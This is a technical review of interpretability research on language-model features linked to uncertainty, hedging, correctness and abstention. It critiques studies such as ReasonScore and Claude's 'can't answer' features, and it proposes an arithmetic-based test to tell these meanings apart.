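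4. Score every feature by how much of the autoencoder's activation it supplies inside the windows and outside them.
5. Keep the top 0.3%, which is about 200 features.

If $s_i^{\text{in}}$ is feature *i*'s average activation inside the windows, divided by the total of all the features' averages there, and $s_i^{\text{out}}$ is the same share outside them, then

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = s_i^{\text{in}}\, H_i^{\alpha} - s_i^{\text{out}}, \qquad H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r=1}^{10} p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

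Here *p*ᵢ(*r*) is the share of the feature's windowed activation that occurs near word *r*, and *H*ᵢ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. The researchers set α to 0.7. A feature equally active near all ten words has an *H* of 1 and keeps its full share. One equally active near only two of them has an *H* of 0.30 and keeps 43% of its share. A feature that responds to "wait" alone has an *H* of 0, so its score cannot be positive.

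Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with the most promising ones, adding twice the feature's maximum activation. The table gives accuracy by majority vote over four solutions, with the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens:

| Steering | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
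|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| Feature 61104, "uncertainty" | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| Feature 25953, "exploration" | 60.0% (12.8) | 94.2% (4.2) | 53.0% (8.1) |
| Feature 4395, "reflection" | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |

The gains may be smaller than they look. The uncertainty feature's gain on AIME 2024 is four of 30 problems, the largest among the ten features tested. The researchers chose nine of those ten because they did best on MATH-500, which inflates the MATH-500 results. The main comparison is also with an unsteered model, so it doesn't control for the effect of steering equally hard with unrelated features.

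A bigger problem for the "uncertainty" label is that steering with the feature made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three benchmarks. A model that doubted its answers more would probably check them more, which would make its reasoning longer. So even if the gain in accuracy is real, it is poor evidence that the feature represents doubt.

### Why the vocabulary matters

Selecting features by their activity near certain words favours features that detect the words themselves. A detector of hedging vocabulary would score highly, since it would fire in all ten kinds of window and rarely anywhere else. The evenness term excludes a detector of one word but rewards a detector of the whole group. A feature that fired whenever the model was about to write a fluent wrong answer would score badly, because most of its activity would fall outside the windows. The selection rule itself introduces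 this lexical confound, so reading the top-activating examples afterwards cannot remove it.

Ma and colleagues include vocabulary-based selection in their criticism of reasoning features. They add that steering with a feature that detects "wait" could change the model's writing even if the feature does not represent reflection. But their token-injection tests used features chosen by other methods, so the tests do not show that these 46 features would fail.

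Galichin and colleagues have a reasonable case on the other side. They used windows because a feature involved in a change of direction should be active before and after the word that signals it. They also required each of the 46 features to fire in varied problems and to have an interpretable effect on the output. Their best evidence comes from comparing autoencoders trained in different conditions, where a feature counts as present if some feature in the other autoencoder has nearly the same direction:

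| Model and text used for training | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text | 51–60% |

The comparison with the base model is good evidence that the directions are specific to the reasoning model, but weaker evidence about what they represent. Features that only detect hedging words could be missing from the base model, even though both models process the same words, because fine-tuning can change the direction a model uses for a word. This is especially likely if the word now leads to a different continuation. For example, "wait" may come before "for me" in ordinary text, but it usually comes before a correction in a reasoning model's solution.

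ReasonScore can rise without better reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked the score during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The scores of 35 features rose only when the model trained on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, compared with five features for easy problems and four for medium ones. But the model trained on the failed problems scored 65.0% on MATH-500, compared with 72.2% after training on all the problems. The features strengthened by training on the failed problems included ones for linking phrases, LaTeX subscripts and the letters that name points in geometry.

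The ReasonScore results so far support labelling feature 61104 "active around hedging and reflective words". Measuring its activation on fluent wrong answers and hedged right ones would show whether a stronger label is justified.

### Are uncertainty and correctness separate?

In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to avoid hedging words. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and calculated the entropy of each model's distribution over the four answer letters. They counted questions in the lowest quarter of entropy as confident and those in the highest quarter as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

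They then made two comparisons for every feature. To find features related to uncertainty, they compared uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones. To find features related to errors, they compared confident wrong answers with confident correct ones. A feature qualified if its activation was significantly higher in the first group of a comparison, which gave three sets:

| Set | Features in Llama | Features in Gemma | Result of suppressing them |
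|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | A single feature lowered accuracy by as much as 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 | Accuracy changed by an average of −0.03 points in Llama and −0.01 in Gemma |
| Both | 102 | 934 | Suppressing a selected subset together raised accuracy by 1.1 points in Llama and 0.2 in Gemma |

The subset in the last row contained 55 features in Llama and 39 in Gemma. Patel and colleagues used half of the questions to choose features that each reduced entropy without reducing accuracy when suppressed, then suppressed them together on the other half. In Llama, entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205 and accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0%. Suppressing random active features selected by the same rule left both almost unchanged. Gemma's accuracy gain was about 14 questions out of 7,021, which could be chance.

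When the researchers chose Llama features only for reducing entropy, entropy fell by about as much as it did under the better selection rule, but accuracy dropped by 10.8 points. The model became more confident but less accurate, so a feature that controls the spread of the distribution does not necessarily track whether the answer is right.

The study gives weaker support for separate "incorrectness" features. A classifier using them predicted errors little better than chance. Patel and colleagues also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some probably qualified by luck. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead of comparing the extremes, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that set, and most moved to the set linked to both uncertainty and incorrectness. The features called "inert" may be a poorly defined group rather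 than a real kind of feature.

The claim that uncertainty features are essential should also be treated with caution. The 10.2-point drop came from one feature in Llama's last layer, where the model is about to choose an answer letter. That feature could help the model choose among plausible options, in which case the label "uncertainty" would describe when it fires but not what it does. A matched control would show how much of the drop comes from general damage to the model.

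Patel and colleagues also used three of the features in the "both" set to decide which questions Llama should answer. Accuracy rose from 62% to 81% when Llama answered only the 53% of questions it seemed most likely to get right, judging by these features. When the prompt instead offered "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model chose it on only 9% of questions and was 64% accurate on the rest, so its tendency to abstain is evidently a poor guide to whether it will be correct. The entropy of the model's output over the answer letters predicted correct answers slightly better than the three features did, with an AUC of 0.805 compared with 0.787.

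### Verbal overconfidence

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) studies uncertainty that comes from the question. In its stories, an object is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the model should say that the object "is" in the third. If it rules out only one, the model should say that the object "might" be there. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B on 300 uncertain stories and 150 certain ones, with its written reasoning turned off.

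They ranked transcoder features from the middle layers on two measures. One was how differently the feature fired in the two kinds of story. The other was how strongly it pushed the model towards "might" and "could" instead of "is" and "did". They then boosted the 20 highest-ranked uncertainty features on stories where the model had been overconfident:

| How the model could express uncertainty | Overconfident answers tested | Corrected by the boost |
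|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| A confidence score below 5 out of 5 | 241 | 1 |

The first row used a boost of at least 2.5 times, and the others used three times. Suppressing the same 20 features on stories where the model had correctly expressed uncertainty cut the rate from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features left answers expressing certainty at 100%, and random features had no effect in either test. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-4B is assertive by default, and that a small group of features overrides this when the story warrants uncertainty.

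The results for "might" are strong evidence that the features control hedging words, but success was likely because the researchers chose features that already promoted those words. The 30 answers that changed to "I don't know" are more informative. The researchers did not select for that phrase, so the features must affect something broader than a preference for "might". The effect on abstention is still partial, and the features had almost no influence on the numerical scores, where the model already gave a 5 with an average probability of 95%.

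It is also unclear whether the boost improves the model's judgement. The researchers applied it only to answers they knew were overconfident, so the test could not show whether it would also change a correct "is" to an incorrect "might". In a separate test with everyday questions, boosting changed "someone can start a fire using kindling" to "someone could", although kindling is an ordinary way to start a fire. Boosting would be a useful correction only if it left correctly confident answers unchanged.

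These features may have little to do with hard sums. The uncertain stories don't give enough information for an answer, whereas 4,738 + 2,594 has one correct answer even if a model often gets it wrong. A closer arithmetic equivalent would be "I add 5 or 6 to 47. Is the result 52?", where the right reply is "It might be".

### Confidence spread over many features

A model can contain information about whether an answer is correct without any one feature representing it. Cho and colleagues compared 24,576 features from a middle layer of GPT-2 small with the correctness of answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The strongest correlation for any feature was 0.238, which means that it explained less than 6% of the variance in correctness, while a linear probe explained over 35%.

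Across 11 models, Cho and colleagues found that two to eight dimensions best separated correct from incorrect answers, so the probe's advantage does not mean that the signal is complicated. An autoencoder can divide even a low-dimensional signal among many features. The GPT-2 result may also understate what features can do, because it came from layer 6, while the probe worked best in the final layer.

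The features most associated with wrong answers responded to hedging language and abstract ideas, and those most associated with right answers responded to names, numbers and specific facts. The answers came from the dataset, so their hedging did not reflect GPT-2's uncertainty. Choosing features by correctness can therefore introduce the same lexical confound that affects ReasonScore.

Uncertainty may also appear in the relations between features. In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026) proposed that features compete when a model is uncertain. Harshavardhan sampled 20 answers per factual question from Gemma 2 2B, then selected 200 questions with high-entropy answers and 200 with low-entropy answers. For each question, he or she calculated how far the directions of the 50 most active features in layer 10 opposed one another. This rivalry score predicted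 correct answers with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the model's top token.

Steering along the difference between two rival features changed the model's output on 20% of prompts, compared with 14% for a random direction. The effect is modest, and a change in output does not necessarily mean a change in certainty. Both predictors would probably perform worse on ordinary questions, because the test questions were chosen from the two extremes of entropy. Rivalry might help explain which concepts are competing, but the output probability is a better starting point for someone who only wants to predict errors.

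Output probability can be a poor guide to correctness when a model is confidently wrong. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether given answers were correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. Its AUC was 0.93–0.95 on three ordinary question sets but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA, where the model confidently repeats misconceptions. A probe trained on the model's internal vectors reached 0.93 on TruthfulQA. However, probes trained on TruthfulQA transferred poorly to other question sets, with average AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model. A direction that identifies misconceptions may therefore not help find missed carries in arithmetic.

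### "Can't answer" features in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues studied abstention by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar, and the model apologises instead of answering. A group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that fire on almost any conversation with a user activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the group and the model answers "Basketball".

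Interventions mostly supported these labels. Activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most effects required activations far above normal levels. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

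A third question shows that the label "known answer" is too strong. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. These features seem to respond to a familiar name, whether or not the model can answer the question about it. The suppression result supports a label about abstention, while the wrong answer is evidence against a label about correctness.

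The same mistake could easily happen in arithmetic, where the numbers and the plus sign are always familiar. If "known answer" features fire on every sum, they will suppress abstention on 4,738 + 2,594 even when the model is about to write the wrong answer, 7,232.

### A test with sums

None of these studies tested uncertainty features on bare arithmetic. The ReasonScore work comes closest because much of its text and most of its benchmarks are mathematical, but its models write long solutions full of the words in question. Patel and colleagues used academic multiple-choice questions, and Mazzaccara and colleagues used logic stories. The results on GPT-2, feature rivalry and Claude's "can't answer" features all come from factual questions.

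Bare sums such as "4738 + 2594 =" can vary in difficulty without containing any hedging words. The first step is to measure difficulty for the particular model, because a sum that looks hard to a person may be easy for the model. The reinforcement learning study used the success rate over eight attempts, which is fairly coarse. A model that gets a sum right 80% of the time would still get all eight right about 17% of the time, so 50 attempts would be safer.

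Long numbers are harder to add, but a feature that fires on them could be responding to their length. It is better to compare sums of equal length that differ in one digit. If a model estimates carries with some noise, as Wen and colleagues proposed, these three sums should differ in difficulty at the hundreds digit:

| Sum | Total of the last two digits | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 312 + 247 = 559 | 59 | Easy, because the total is far from 100 |
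| 352 + 247 = 599 | 99 | Hard, because the total is just below 100 |
| 353 + 247 = 600 | 100 | Hard, because the total only just produces a carry |

A difficulty feature should fire only on the second and third sums. A feature that detects nines in the answer would fire only on the first and second, and a carry feature would fire only on the third. Many current models never fail on three-digit sums, so an actual test would use the same patterns within longer numbers.

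The next step is to separate the four meanings. A researcher can sort the sums by the model's entropy and by whether its most likely answer is correct, then add two sets of easy sums with extra wording:

| Input | Hedging words | Spread-out distribution | Most likely answer is wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An easy sum | No | No | No | No |
| An easy sum after "Hmm, maybe" | Yes | No | No | No |
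| A hard sum with the probability split, but the right answer ahead | No | Yes | No | No |
| A hard sum with nearly all the probability on a wrong answer | No | No | Yes | No |
| An easy sum with the instruction "Write ? if you have no calculator" | No | No | No | Yes |

Researchers should check each "yes" and "no" against the model's outputs before testing any feature. The fourth row, which needs confident mistakes, will be the hardest to fill, because a model often spreads its probability over several answers on problems it usually gets wrong. Only this row distinguishes a feature for likely errors from one for entropy. If the model makes too few confident mistakes, researchers can compare right and wrong answers with nearly equal entropy. A feature that predicts errors overall but not among these answers gives no information about errors beyond the output probability.

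The token at which the feature fires also matters. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) disrupted Gemma 3 27B's assessment of an answer, then restored the original vector at one position at a time. Restoring it at one of the positions before the stated confidence brought part of the confidence back, but restoring it at the next token had almost no effect. A test that records activations only at the equals sign could therefore miss a feature that tracks confidence in the answer but fires only after the model has written it.

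Researchers can then steer each feature, with matched controls, to test what it does. Steering a hedging feature should add words such as "maybe" without changing the number. Steering a feature for a spread-out distribution should make other answers more likely, and steering an abstention feature should raise the probability of "?" when the prompt allows it. Steering a feature for likely errors may change nothing, in which case the label can describe when the feature fires but not how the model uses it.
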